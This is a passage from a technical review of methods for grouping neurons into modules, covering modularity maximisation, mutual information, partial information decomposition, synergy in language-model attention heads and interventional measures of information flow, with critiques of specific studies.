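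Both algorithms involve randomness, so separate runs can produce different groups. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) describes one remedy that runs Louvain 100 times and counts how often each pair of nodes lands in the same group. Hierarchical clustering of these counts gives the final groups.

If the researcher multiplies the chance term by a resolution parameter, γ, the number of groups still depends on the value chosen for γ. For the six neurons, dividing them into the two trios gives the highest Q when γ is between 0.26 and 2.6. Below this range the best division is a single group, and above it, six separate neurons. The usual value is 1, mostly by convention.

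Q also favours groups with similar total link strength, which could matter for neural networks because their modules may differ greatly in size. Rosvall and Bergstrom describe this bias in *An information-theoretic framework for resolving community structure in complex networks*, and tested it on artificial networks of 128 nodes with one group of 96 and one of 32. Maximising Q never gave the correct number of groups in 100 networks at any of three difficulty levels. It gave about five groups on average instead of two.

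Their alternative is to choose the division that gives the shortest description of the network. The description lists each node's group, the number of links within and between groups, and any further information needed to identify the exact links. Adding groups lengthens the first two parts and shortens the last, so the total has a minimum. On the same networks, this method found the right number of groups in 100%, 80% and 6% of cases as the groups became harder to distinguish. When it failed, it usually found too few. The method as they present it works on links that are either present or absent, so a researcher would first have to threshold the MI scores.

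### Baselines

A positive Q is weak evidence of modules. The chance term gives the expected similarity for one fixed division, but the algorithm picks the best of an enormous number of divisions, some of which will fit the noise. Rosvall and Bergstrom note that maximising Q typically finds several modules even in a random network.

The first baseline is therefore the same analysis on shuffled activations. The researcher shuffles each neuron's column independently, so each neuron keeps its distribution of values, but each row now mixes values from different photographs. The true MI between neurons is then zero, so any nonzero scores come from the estimator, and any groups come from the clustering algorithm fitting noise. This baseline is easy to beat, however. If bright photographs raise the activations of many neurons at once, the real activations will give higher scores than the shuffled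 ones whether or not the network has modules.

Untrained networks are a more demanding comparison. Neurons with random weights still share information, because they receive the same inputs and neighbouring pixels resemble each other. In a convolutional network, which applies small filters across an image, the design adds further structure. If the same analysis finds equally distinct groups in an untrained network, training can't explain the groups in the trained one.

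Repeated training runs show whether the groups depend on accidents of a particular run. The four classifiers that Li and colleagues compared were almost equally accurate, at 58.65% to 58.84%, even though many units in one had no close counterpart in another. They suggest this could happen if, for example, one network used six units to represent faces and another used five. Neuron 17 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 17 in another, so to compare groups, a researcher has to match neurons by their activations on the same inputs and then check whether the matched neurons fall into the same groups. Running the analysis on separate halves of the inputs takes less compute than retraining, but it tests only whether the measurement is stable.

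Ablation experiments need a baseline too, because removing many neurons usually hurts performance, regardless of which ones are removed. Hod and colleagues compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. Disproportionately many of their groups were more important to performance than the random ones, but the average group wasn't always more important. So a division can be mostly arbitrary even if removing a few of its groups hurts performance.

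### Five systems that group neurons

Two of the best-known systems of this kind use MI. *On Network Science and Mutual Information for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Davis, Bhatt and colleagues, 2019) presents Neural InformationFlow. *Modular-Relatedness for Continual Learning* uses an objective that minimises Rényi MI between whole groups, so it doesn't need a table of pairwise scores.

The other three use measures other than MI. *On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture* (Mostafa and Mondal, 2021) uses co-activation, meaning that two neurons are strongly active on the same inputs. So does ULCMOD, a system for language models from *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026). InnerSightNet, introduced in *Inner Information Analysis Algorithm for Deep Neural Network Based on Community* (Lan, Xiao and colleagues,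 2025), uses weights in ordinary layers and the similarity of outputs in convolutional layers. None of the five uses correlation coefficients, unlike NeuroX and the method of Hod and colleagues.

| System | Units | Data | Score | Grouping | Groups ablated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Information Flow (Davis and colleagues) | Neurons in networks with one or two layers | Measurements of iris flowers and banknotes | MI between neurons in consecutive layers | Maximising Q | No |
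| *Modular-Relatedness for Continual Learning* | Neurons in two hidden layers of 100 | Images of clothing with rearranged pixels | Rényi MI between groups | Minimising the total over pairs of groups | No |
| Neuron communities (Mostafa and Mondal) | Neurons in layers of 64 to 8,192 | Images of digits, clothing, objects and plants | Co-activation within each class | Louvain, or one group per class | No |
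| InnerSightNet (Lan and colleagues) | Neurons or filters in layers of 32 to 128 | Images of digits, cats and dogs | Weights, or similarity of outputs | Mixture model | Yes |
| ULCMOD (Yu and colleagues) | Neurons in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters | Instruction texts in seven categories | Average size of activation on each text | Alternating reassignment of neurons and texts | No |

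Davis and colleagues used the procedure closest to the one described above. They estimated MI with versions of the nearest-neighbour and neural estimators, built a network of neurons from the scores, and maximised Q at the standard resolution. Their classifiers were more than 96% accurate but so small that the communities are hard to interpret. One network's last hidden layer had five neurons, two of which had zero activation and passed on no information.

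Davis and colleagues' graph has links only between consecutive layers, so neurons in the same layer can be grouped together only through shared neighbours. The chance term of Q still predicts some similarity within a layer, where the graph has none, so the division partly reflects how they built the graph. They also removed links that carried little information and found that accuracy held up well at first but eventually fell to 33%, the level of guessing among three classes. This tests how much the links matter, but not whether the communities do separate jobs.

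*Modular-Relatedness for Continual Learning* uses groups of neurons to help a network learn ten tasks in sequence without forgetting the earlier ones. Its main experiments divide each layer into 5 or 20 groups based on the network's weights, not on MI. The method often improved on the techniques it modified. On the clothing images, for instance, average accuracy after the last task rose from 42% to 62%.

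The choice of groups seems to have contributed little to this gain. In a later comparison on the clothing images, weight-based groups gave 64.3% and random groups 63.9%, with standard errors of about half a point. Random groups did exactly as well on images of letters and slightly better on one of two sets of digits. MI-based grouping appears only in a small supplementary test on the clothing images, where the groups, including the random ones, became more independent as the network learned more tasks. The paper suggests that the training method may impose modularity on whatever groups it starts with. If so, low MI between the groups at the end is not evidence that the algorithm discovered existing modules.

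Mostafa and Mondal studied how groups change during training. For each class of images, they listed the 50 neurons in a layer with the highest average activation. They scored each pair on the list by the fraction of the class's images on which both neurons exceeded their own averages, and added up the pair's scores over all classes. In the first hidden layer of a digit classifier, the number of neurons that appeared on only one digit's list rose from 110 to 156 between the first and last recordings. Q also tended to rise with accuracy. In the second hidden layer, the correlation between accuracy and a version of Q that allows overlapping groups was 0.77 for digits and 0.78 for clothing.

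Much of this structure comes from how the score is defined. Two neurons are linked only if they appear on the same class's list, so each class contributes a block of 50 linked neurons, and Q is higher when the blocks overlap less. Even independent neurons get a positive score, because if each exceeds its average on half of the images, both do so on a quarter of them. The experiment therefore mainly tracks how far the classes come to use different neurons.

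Mostafa and Mondal also trained networks on randomly assigned labels as a control. The correlations were less consistent, ranging from −0.63 to 0.48 over two layers and two datasets with the same version of Q. However, these networks reached a training accuracy of only 11% or 12%, where guessing gives 10%, so there was little change in accuracy for Q to correlate with. Networks that had memorised the random labels would have been a better control for testing whether Q rises with any successful training or only when there are real classes to learn.

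InnerSightNet is the only one of the five with ablation results for its groups. For ordinary layers, it first classifies each connection to the neighbouring layers as present or absent, then groups neurons with similar patterns of connections. Neurons in the same group therefore have similar positions in the network but may not share much information. InnerSightNet tries every number of groups up to 20 and keeps the one with the best score. Lan and colleagues also call this score Q, but it combines similarity in sensitivity to inputs, similarity of outputs and a variant of modularity. For a layer of 128 units, the analysis takes about four hours in an ordinary network and seven in a convolutional one.

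In a digit classifier with hidden layers of 128, 64 and 32 neurons, the method found 14, 15 and 10 groups. Removing one first-layer group caused fairly specific damage, reducing accuracy on the digit 3 by 33 percentage points and on 1 and 2 by 5 to 6 points. In a classifier of cats and dogs, the second convolutional layer had groups of 47, 14 and 3 filters. Removing the group of 47 left accuracy unchanged at 98.7%. Removing the group of 14 reduced it to 94.2%, removing the group of 3 reduced it to 98.1%, and removing both of these smaller groups reduced it to 69.9%. The number of filters removed doesn't explain the damage, since removing these 17 filters reduced accuracy far more than removing the other 47.

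This is good evidence that the method separates important filters from unimportant ones. It is weaker evidence that each group has a distinct function, because the two important groups can largely substitute for each other and every image requires the same decision between cat and dog. When Lan and colleagues kept only the 70 filters in the important groups, out of 224 in the three layers, they still got 93.6% accuracy. Three other grouping methods needed 75 to 105 filters for accuracies of 93.4% to 94.2%. A comparison with random sets of 70 filters would be useful.

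ULCMOD avoids scoring the billions of neuron pairs in a language model by grouping neurons and texts together. Each module is a set of neurons and a set of texts on which those neurons are unusually active. The objective is the average activation within modules multiplied by a measure of how balanced their sizes are. Without the second factor, the result might be one huge module and many tiny ones. The algorithm moves each neuron to the module that most improves the objective, does the same for each text, and repeats until nothing changes. Yu and colleagues set the number of modules to 5, 10, 15 or 20.

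ULCMOD scored higher on its own objective than five standard clustering methods, including k-means, hierarchical and spectral clustering. This is expected, since the other methods don't try to maximise that objective. In a more independent test, a linear classifier predicted a text's category from only the average activation of each module. With ten modules in the largest model, the classifier was 75.4% accurate using ULCMOD's modules and 73.4% accurate using those from the best alternative. The small difference suggests that information about the category is spread widely enough for many groupings to capture it. Testing random groups of neurons would show how much of the accuracy depends on clustering.

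The groups also became more specific as the number of modules increased. With 20 modules instead of ten, several modules replaced the one for algorithmic programming, including one for analysing and debugging code. These labels come from language models' summaries of the texts that most activated each module. They describe when the neurons are active, and the paper reports no experiment that removes a module to test whether the model loses the corresponding ability.

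### Grouping by influence on the output

A much larger experiment from November 2026 suggests that co-activation alone may be a poor guide to what neurons do. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues grouped neurons in Llama-3.1-8B by their influence on the same predictions. For each of ten million prompts, they multiplied each neuron's activation by the gradient of the log-probability of the model's most likely next token. They used the size of this product to estimate how much the neuron affected the prediction, kept the top five neurons in each layer, and counted how often each pair appeared together.

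Neurons that are often in the top five will often appear there together by chance, so Shilov and colleagues converted each count into a z-score, which measures how far it exceeds the count expected from the neurons' separate frequencies. They kept only pairs with a z-score of at least 8, then ran Leiden at six resolutions. Instead of Q, they used a score that subtracts the same constant from every pair within a group. In the example of six neurons, the two trios are the best division for any constant between 0.05 and 0.5 bits.

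They then tested the groups on new prompts by ablation, always keeping a few neurons that are important on more than 20% of prompts. To pass on a prompt, a group had to meet three conditions within some set of layers. Removing the group had to change the model's prediction substantially. Removing nearly all the other neurons in those layers had to leave the prediction almost intact. Removing the group and the others together had to change it substantially, because the second condition is easy to meet in layers that contribute nothing. On 10.3% of the prompts, at least one group of 128 neurons or fewer passed in at least one layer.

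In a smaller comparison, with groups built from one million prompts, Shilov and colleagues included a baseline in which they randomly swapped neurons between groups within each layer. The original groups covered 9.9% of prompts and the shuffled groups 2.9%. When they selected neurons using activation but not the gradient, coverage was between 2.5% and 2.7%, slightly worse than the shuffled baseline. This is a serious problem for methods that group the most active neurons. It is weaker evidence against MI, which they did not test and which uses the full range of activations, not just the top five in a layer.

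One of their groups also shows why ablation should remove a whole group at once. Six neurons, each in a different layer, make the model favour words that begin with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues measured the change in predictions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. Removing all six gave a median divergence of 4.99 on prompts ending in "an". Removing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, except for four of the generally important ones, gave only 0.05. In a further test with the other neurons removed, taking away any one of the six made almost no difference because the remaining five compensated, so ablating neurons one at a time would have found nothing.

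## Dependence that pairs of neurons do not show

Most grouping methods start from a matrix of similarity scores for pairs of neurons. Even if every score is exact, the matrix can miss a group entirely.

Suppose neurons A and B are independent and each is on for half of the inputs. Neuron C computes their exclusive-or, which means that it is on when exactly one of them is. Four patterns occur, each on a quarter of the inputs:

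| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | off |
| on | off | on |
| off | on | on |
| on | on | off |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of on and off, so every pair of neurons shares 0 bits. Yet A and B together determine C, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The separate entropies sum to 3 bits and the joint entropy is 2 bits, so the total correlation is 1 bit. A clustering algorithm would receive a matrix of zeros, which provides no basis for grouping the three neurons.

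Checking triples as well as pairs wouldn't solve the problem in general. For example, nine neurons could be independent and each on half the time, while a tenth is on exactly when an odd number of the nine are on. Any nine of these ten neurons are independent of each other, so the dependence shows up only when all ten are checked together.

The zeros are exact only because A and B are each on half the time. If each is on for 10% of inputs, C has an entropy of 0.68 bits and shares 0.21 bits with each of them, which a good estimator would detect. In other cases, pairs share much less. In the earlier example of a network that tests two-digit numbers for divisibility by seven, each digit alone shares only 0.014 bits with the answer, while the two digits together share all 0.61 bits of its entropy.

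C may also be in a later layer. Then, as with the two digits, no statistic of A and B alone could show that the network combines them.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

*Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) introduced partial information decomposition (PID), which can describe such cases. PID divides the information that several source variables carry about a target variable. Information is redundant if each source carries it, unique if only one source does, and synergistic if it is available only from the sources together. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with letters. Two letters with the same message carry it redundantly, while an encrypted letter and a letter explaining how to decrypt it carry the message synergistically. In the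 exclusive-or example, all the information that A and B carry about C is synergistic.

For sources X and Y and a target T, the parts must satisfy

I(X;T) = redundant + unique to X

I(Y;T) = redundant + unique to Y

I(X,Y;T) = redundant + unique to X + unique to Y + synergistic

Riedl and Rosas (2026) point out in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that this gives three equations for four unknowns. Mutual information determines the difference between redundancy and synergy, but not the size of either.

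For example, let the target be three independent fair bits. If X contains bits 1 and 2 and Y contains bit 3, X and Y have nothing in common, and each is useful without the other. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) describes a different arrangement: X contains bit 1, bit 2 and an encrypted copy of bit 3, while Y contains bit 2 and the key. Here bit 1 is unique to X, bit 2 is redundant and bit 3 is synergistic. In both arrangements, X shares 2 bits of information with the target, Y shares 1 and the two together share 3, so no calculation from these three figures can distinguish the arrangements.

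Total correlation combines all dependence into one amount, as Williams and Beer note, so it can't distinguish dependence among three neurons from dependence between two. It is 1 bit for the exclusive-or trio, and also 1 bit for two identical balanced neurons and an unrelated third.

The missing equation has to come from a definition of redundancy. Williams and Beer proposed finding how much information each source provides about each value of the target, keeping the smaller amount for each value, and averaging over the values. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argued that this does not fully capture the concept. Two sources can provide equal amounts of different information. For both arrangements of the three bits, the definition gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, even though X and Y have nothing in common in the arrangement without encryption.

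Researchers have disagreed ever since about a simpler case, in which X and Y are independent fair bits and the target is the pair (X, Y). Williams and Beer's definition gives 1 bit of redundancy. Many researchers think it should give zero because the sources are independent. Others reply that the target's four values could be relabeled A, B, C and D. Each source would then rule out two of the four letters, and the probabilities would not show that the sources are about different parts of the target. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 proposed approaches to PID and find no consensus on which is best.

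A cleverer definition can't satisfy everyone. Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering unique information*, showed that one decomposition for two sources has no extension to more sources that keeps every part non-negative. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, proved that no decomposition can have all three of the following properties, although ordinary mutual information has a version of each:

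- No part is ever negative.
- Relabelling the values of a variable changes nothing.
- The redundancy about a pair of targets equals the redundancy about one of them plus the redundancy about the other when the first is known.

A measured amount of synergy therefore always depends on a choice of definition, and researchers can reasonably disagree about that choice.

### A synergistic core in language models

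In January 2026, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues applied these ideas to language models in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*. They used units larger than neurons. In most models these were attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that gather information from other positions in the text. In DeepSeek V2 Lite they were experts, which are alternative blocks within a layer. Only some experts process each token (a word or piece of a word).

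Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues gave the models 60 prompts, ranging from grammar correction to creative writing, and recorded every unit during a response of 100 tokens. A unit's output at each token is a vector, and they kept only its length. For each pair of units, the sources were the two lengths at one token and the target was the two lengths at the next. An extension of PID splits the mutual information between the sources and the target into 16 parts, of which they used two. Their synergy score is the information that the pair carries only jointly at both tokens. Their redundancy score is the information that each unit carries at both tokens.

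They averaged each unit's scores over all its partners, ranked the units by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted one rank from the other. In Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V2 Lite, the most synergistic units were concentrated in the middle layers, while the early and late layers were mostly redundant. In checkpoints of another model, Pythia-1B, this pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually, so the transformer design alone does not produce it.

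Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then tested how much the models depend on the synergistic units. Removing units in order of their synergy ranking changed the models' predictions more than removing them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic 25% of units reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding noise to random units, and adding noise to the redundant units reduced accuracy the least.

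They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B while updating only half of its attention heads, with five runs for each choice of heads. With reinforcement learning, training the most synergistic half gave higher accuracy than training a random half (Hedges' g ≈ 1.4) or the most redundant half (g ≈ 5.0). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between runs, with a correction for small samples. A value of 5 means the difference was very consistent, but the gain in accuracy could still be modest if the runs varied little. With supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from worked solutions, the three choices did not differ significantly.

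In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, a separate group (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of measure on responses to ten mathematics questions and reported the same middle-layer pattern in five models from the Qwen3, Llama and Gemma families. Removing synergistic heads again did the most damage and removing redundant heads the least.

The pattern therefore seems robust, but it is less clear whether the units compute something together. The random units come from the whole model, while the synergistic ones come mostly from the middle layers, so the ablation results could reflect the importance of those layers. Comparing synergistic heads with random heads from the same layers would distinguish between the two explanations.

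The definition of redundancy causes a further problem. According to Riedl and Rosas, the core study defined redundancy as the smaller of the sources' mutual informations, and Zhang and colleagues give the resulting formulas. If two unrelated heads each share 0.5 bits with their own next value, the formulas give a synergy score of 1 bit and a redundancy score of 0. A head can therefore rank as synergistic just because it behaves unlike the others. That would also explain the ablation results, since a model can't easily replace a head that no other head duplicates.

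The core study also computes its measure pair by pair. Riedl and Rosas note that its claims are about synergy between two units, not larger groups, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own work. The method could even miss the exclusive-or. Suppose heads A and B switch on and off at random from token to token, and head C at the next token is the exclusive-or of the two. All three pairs score zero, because the target for A and B is their own next values, not C's.

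### What pairwise scores group together

Looking for high mutual information (MI) is a good way to find neurons that repeat each other, which dropout (switching off random neurons during training) may encourage. Neurons that compute something together may share little information, because each supplies what the others lack. Clustering neurons by MI may therefore group near-duplicates together and spread the neurons that work together on a task over several groups.

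The core study, by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, offers some evidence that this matters in practice. When they built networks from their scores, the redundancy networks were more modular, while the synergy networks had higher global efficiency, meaning shorter paths between units. Redundancy, which clustered more neatly, was strongest among the units whose disruption did the least damage. This is discouraging for an auditor who hopes the clearest groups will also be the most important, although a result about the lengths of attention heads' outputs may not carry over to neurons.

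Testing units one at a time can also miss joint effects, as with the six neurons that favour vowels after "an". *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) tested all 1,024 subsets of ten attention heads in GPT-2 on a task that involves identifying the indirect object of a sentence. Three heads had almost no effect individually but contributed substantially in pairs. This is synergy in the heads' effects on the output, which can differ from synergy in the information they carry. For example, heads that can compensate for each other's removal have a joint effect even if they carry the same information.

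### The cost of going beyond pairs

Scoring every pair in a layer of 4,096 neurons is feasible with a fast estimator, but the layer has 11.4 billion triples and about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ groups of six. At a millisecond per group, scoring all the triples would take about four months, and scoring all the groups of six would take about 200 million years.

Decomposing the information within a group is also expensive. Two sources give 4 parts, three give 18, four give 166, five give 7,579 and six give about 7.8 million. Mutual information supplies only 2ⁿ − 1 equations for n sources, or 63 for six, and the definition of redundancy has to supply the rest. Riedl and Rosas consider the full decomposition intractable for six or more sources. They list four ways around this:

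- Calculate only the parts of interest.
- Use a coarser decomposition whose size grows in proportion to the number of sources.
- Decompose many small subsets, such as all triples, and combine the results.
- Calculate a single number that summarises the balance between redundancy and synergy.

The best-known summary of this kind is the O-information. For n variables Z₁, …, Zₙ, it is

Ω = (n − 2) H(Z) + Σⱼ [H(Zⱼ) − H(Z without Zⱼ)]

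where H(Z) is the joint entropy of all of them. A positive value means that redundancy dominates, and a negative value means that synergy does. Three copies of a fair bit give +1 bit and the exclusive-or trio gives −1 bit. A group made of both trios gives 0, the same as six unrelated neurons, because the two kinds of dependence cancel.

Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022), in *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, measured the O-information of groups of neurons together with the image's label in 20 small digit classifiers, each with three hidden layers of 20 neurons. They could check all 38,760 groups of six neurons in a layer, and they built larger groups by adding one neuron at a time to the best group so far. Redundancy dominated the first layer and synergy the last. When they retrained parts of the networks from their initial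 weights, keeping the most synergistic neurons reduced accuracy the least, while choosing neurons by their individual MI with the label did about as well as choosing at random.

This is encouraging evidence that groups can matter in ways that individual scores don't show. However, Clauw and colleagues estimated entropies by transforming each variable to a Gaussian and treating the joint distribution as Gaussian too, so the estimates depend only on correlations between pairs. This method can detect synergy when a variable is the sum of two others, but it would give the exclusive-or trio a score of zero.

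Estimating joint entropies without such an assumption takes a lot of data. In *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, Bouchaffra (2026) recorded which positions each head attended to most in 500 mathematics problems, and concluded that every triple of heads he examined was redundant. In the first layer of the language model BERT, almost every pair of heads shared 6.215 nats. This is the natural logarithm of 500, so it probably reflects the number of inputs rather than a relationship between the heads, as in the earlier example with 4,096 inputs.

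PID is more practical with two large sources and a simple target. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) treats a model's representations of an image and of a question as the sources, and its choice among two to four answers as the target. It uses a neural estimator to compare 26 models of up to 90 billion parameters. The same approach could test whether two groups of neurons contribute jointly to an answer, but the groups would have to be known already.

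## Shared information and shared function

Even a perfect estimator of mutual information (MI), applied to groups of any size, would measure only how much information neurons share. Two parts of a network can share a lot of information without sending each other signals or doing the same job. To find modules by grouping neurons by MI, we therefore need some further reason to expect that neurons that share information also work together.

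### Ducks and shadows

In *Selection Theorems*, a series of posts written with Avery and Lucius Bushnaq, CallumMcDougall (2022) describes a network that counts both the ducks and the shadows in an image. Suppose training finds a perfectly modular solution, with one track of computation for ducks, another for shadows and no connection between them. Ducks cast many of the shadows in the training images, so images with more ducks tend to have more shadows. The activations of the two tracks then have high mutual information, and a clustering algorithm may well put both tracks in the same group.

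The dependence between the two tracks comes from a common cause, the image, and not from the network. Skis and snow in the earlier example are also dependent through a common cause. The problem is hard to avoid in a feedforward network because every neuron is a function of the same input. Even if the two tracks do unrelated jobs, they will have high MI if each keeps enough detail for someone to roughly reconstruct the image from its activations.

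The usual way to deal with a common cause is to hold it fixed. For example, older children are taller and know more words, but the link between height and vocabulary should largely disappear among children of the same age. The corresponding quantity is conditional MI, written I(B;C|A), which is the number of bits of information B provides about C when A is already known.

Let A be the network's input, and let B and C be two groups of neurons. In a network without noise, A determines both groups, so someone who knows A has nothing left to learn about C:

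I(B;C|A) = H(C|A) − H(C|A,B) = 0 − 0 = 0

This is the right answer for the ducks and shadows, but the formula gives zero for every other pair of groups too. Suppose the input is 345,789. B divides it by three to get 115,263, and C adds this result to the input to get 461,052. C uses B's result, but the input alone determines that result, so the conditional MI is zero. Subtracting only the part of I(B;C) that all three variables share doesn't help either, because in a deterministic network that part is all of I(B;C).

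Entropy does not measure how hard something is to work out. By this standard, anyone who knows a twelve-digit number already has all the information in its prime factors. In the everyday sense, though, a person who needs the factors still gains information when somebody else calculates them and shares the result.

### Mutual information under intervention

CallumMcDougall and the co-authors proposed measuring what happens to C when an experimenter changes B. The experimenter first runs the network on the dataset as usual and records how often B takes each value. In a second run, the experimenter overwrites B on each input with a value drawn at random from those frequencies. The input no longer determines B, so anything that C's activation reveals about B must have travelled from B to C. The measure is

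I(B→C) = Σ P(b) P(c | do(b)) log₂ [ P(c | do(b)) / P(c) ]

The sum runs over all values b and c. The do-operator comes from causal inference and distinguishes setting B to b from observing that B equals b. If P(c) also comes from the second run, the result is an ordinary MI between the values the experimenter imposes and the values C then takes.

Two small networks show the difference between shared information and shared function. In both, neuron B detects ducks and neuron C detects shadows. Each neuron is either on or off and is on for half of the images, and the two agree on 80% of the images. In the first network, both neurons work directly from the pixels. In the second, C copies B but does the opposite on the 20% of images that have some property unrelated to ducks.

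| | B and C both read the pixels | C reads B |
|---|---|---|
| MI | 0.28 bits | 0.28 bits |
| MI given the input | 0 | 0 |
| MI under intervention | 0 | 0.28 bits |

*When the map is better than the territory* (2016) traces the idea to Ay and Polani's "information flow" of 2008 and to "effective information", a measure that Tononi introduced in 2001. *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory* (2020) had already measured effective information between the layers of deep networks. Effective information differs in the values that the experimenter imposes. It uses the distribution with the highest entropy, so an on/off neuron is set to on and off equally often. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) still defines it this way.

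How often the experimenter turns a neuron on can greatly change the result. A neuron that is normally on for 1% of inputs can send at most 0.08 bits if the experimenter keeps to its usual frequencies, but up to 1 bit if on and off are equally likely. The first figure describes how much the neuron communicates in normal use, and the second how much the connection could carry. The 2022 posts tentatively recommended the usual frequencies, with less confidence than any other part of the proposal.

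A more basic limitation for finding modules is that the measure can't simply replace ordinary MI in a similarity matrix for one layer. Neurons in the same layer of a feedforward network don't feed into each other, so their MI under intervention is always zero. The measure can link neurons in different layers, but CallumMcDougall and co-authors were unsure how to apply it to groups that each span several layers and send information both ways. Signals can also take indirect routes. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008), which explains Ay and Polani's measure, notes that isolating the direct flow from one variable to another requires controlling enough other variables to block these routes.

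Intervening on one neuron at a time would also miss the exclusive-or from the previous section. If B is random, C is on half the time whether the experimenter switches A on or off, so the score is zero. The experimenter has to set A and B together to measure the full 1 bit. Overwriting activations also creates combinations that never occur in normal use, such as an active duck neuron in a network whose other neurons are responding to an empty pond. C's response to such combinations may reveal little about how the network usually works.

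The posts also sketch how to turn the measure into a modularity score. The experimenter would divide the network into two modules in every possible way, measure how much information the modules exchange, and choose the division with the least. The score would be the ratio of the average exchange over all divisions to this minimum. It would include some weighting for small modules that naturally send little information, but the authors left the weighting open. They accepted that the full procedure was infeasible, since 100 neurons can be divided in about 6 × 10²⁹ ways. They suggested sampling divisions to estimate the average, and searching for the minimum with a genetic algorithm and a proxy that takes less computation.

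In 2022 this was a proposal without proof. The measure reportedly gave the right answers in a simple thought experiment with coin tosses, but it had not been tried in more complicated situations.

### Grouping by causes and grouping by effects

Lange and colleagues tested whether neurons that respond to the same things usually affect the same things. They compared groups based on what drives the neurons (upstream similarity) with groups based on what the neurons affect (downstream similarity). The two kinds of similarity could easily differ. In a digit classifier, two neurons that both detect a loop at the top of the image would be similar upstream but not downstream if one raised the score for 8 and the other raised the score for 9. A neuron that detects a horizontal bar and one that detects a diagonal stroke might both raise the score for 7, making them similar downstream but not upstream.

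Lange and colleagues trained 270 networks on images of handwritten digits, with nine runs for each of 30 settings. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 units. The settings varied the strength of two penalties on the weights and the rate of dropout, which ranged from 5% to 70% in the networks that used it. They discarded 21 networks that were less than 80% accurate, which left 249, and analysed 500 untrained networks for comparison. They scored each pair of units in a layer in four ways:

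| Measure | Type | Two units are similar if |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | Upstream | their activations rise and fall together, or in opposite directions, across images |
| Input sensitivity | Upstream | the same small changes to the pixels alter both |
| Output sensitivity | Downstream | small changes to either alter the ten outputs in the same way |
| Hessian of the loss | Downstream | the effect of one on the network's error depends on the activity of the other |

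The researchers used each measure with and without normalisation, eight in total, and grouped the units by maximising the modularity score Q. The upstream measures largely agreed with each other, as did the downstream measures, but the two families agreed little. The researchers had expected all eight measures to give broadly consistent groups. Normalisation made little difference.

This split was already present in the untrained networks, and training reduced it slightly. Much of the agreement among the downstream measures was also present before training, while the agreement among the upstream measures appeared only with training.

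None of the eight measures was MI. The closest was covariance, which becomes the absolute correlation when normalised and can miss dependence that MI would detect. An experiment with MI might therefore produce somewhat different groups, but MI would still be an upstream measure. Replacing all the later layers would leave every score unchanged, even though the units might then have completely different effects. MI can therefore reveal downstream groups only where they happen to coincide with upstream ones.

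How often they coincide in larger networks is much less certain. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that digit recognition may not have a meaningful modular solution. If these layers had no real modules, each method would have divided them somewhat arbitrarily, so disagreement would be unsurprising. Repeating the comparison on networks with known modules would show whether the two families of methods agree on those networks.

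Lange and colleagues predicted that dropout would reduce Q by spreading each function over many units, but it raised Q more than either weight penalty did, especially for the upstream measures and in the first hidden layer. The number of groups hardly changed. The units within each group became near-copies of each other, perhaps because a copy can supply the same information when dropout switches a unit off. Someone who compared networks by Q alone could therefore conclude that dropout had made them more modular, although it had mainly duplicated units within groups.

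### Separate neurons for dependent variables

The duck and shadow example assumes that training would keep the two counts apart even though they are related in the data. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) explains when this should happen. In the paper, a representation is modular if each individual neuron depends on at most one source variable. Source variables are the underlying properties that vary across the data, such as an object's position.

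Their theorem covers linear autoencoders, which turn the sources into activations and back using only weighted sums and constants. It assumes that the network reconstructs the sources perfectly and that activations are never negative. It applies to the network that meets these conditions with the least energy, measured by the squared sizes of the activations and weights.

A mixed neuron can be cheaper or more expensive than separate neurons. Suppose that two uncorrelated sources each range from −1 to 1. A neuron that carries one of them needs a constant of 1 to keep its activation from going negative, so two separate neurons add 1² + 1² = 2 to the average squared activity. A neuron that carries their sum needs a constant large enough for the lowest sum that occurs. If both sources are sometimes −1 together, this constant is 2 and adds 4, so separate neurons are cheaper. If the sum never falls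 below −1.2, the constant adds only 1.44, so mixing is cheaper. (Other neurons keep the information needed to tell the sources apart.)

The theorem also allows the sources to be correlated. For two sources with averages of zero, the optimal representation is modular if and only if

(min[w₁s₁ + w₂s₂])² + 2w₁w₂⟨s₁s₂⟩ > (w₁ min s₁)² + (w₂ min s₂)²

for every mixture of the two, with non-zero weights w₁ and w₂. The minima are over the whole dataset, and ⟨s₁s₂⟩ is the average product of the sources. (The formula assumes that each source's sign makes its minimum no further from zero than its maximum.) The condition always holds if every combination of the sources' extreme values occurs somewhere in the data. Dorrell and colleagues call such sources range independent.

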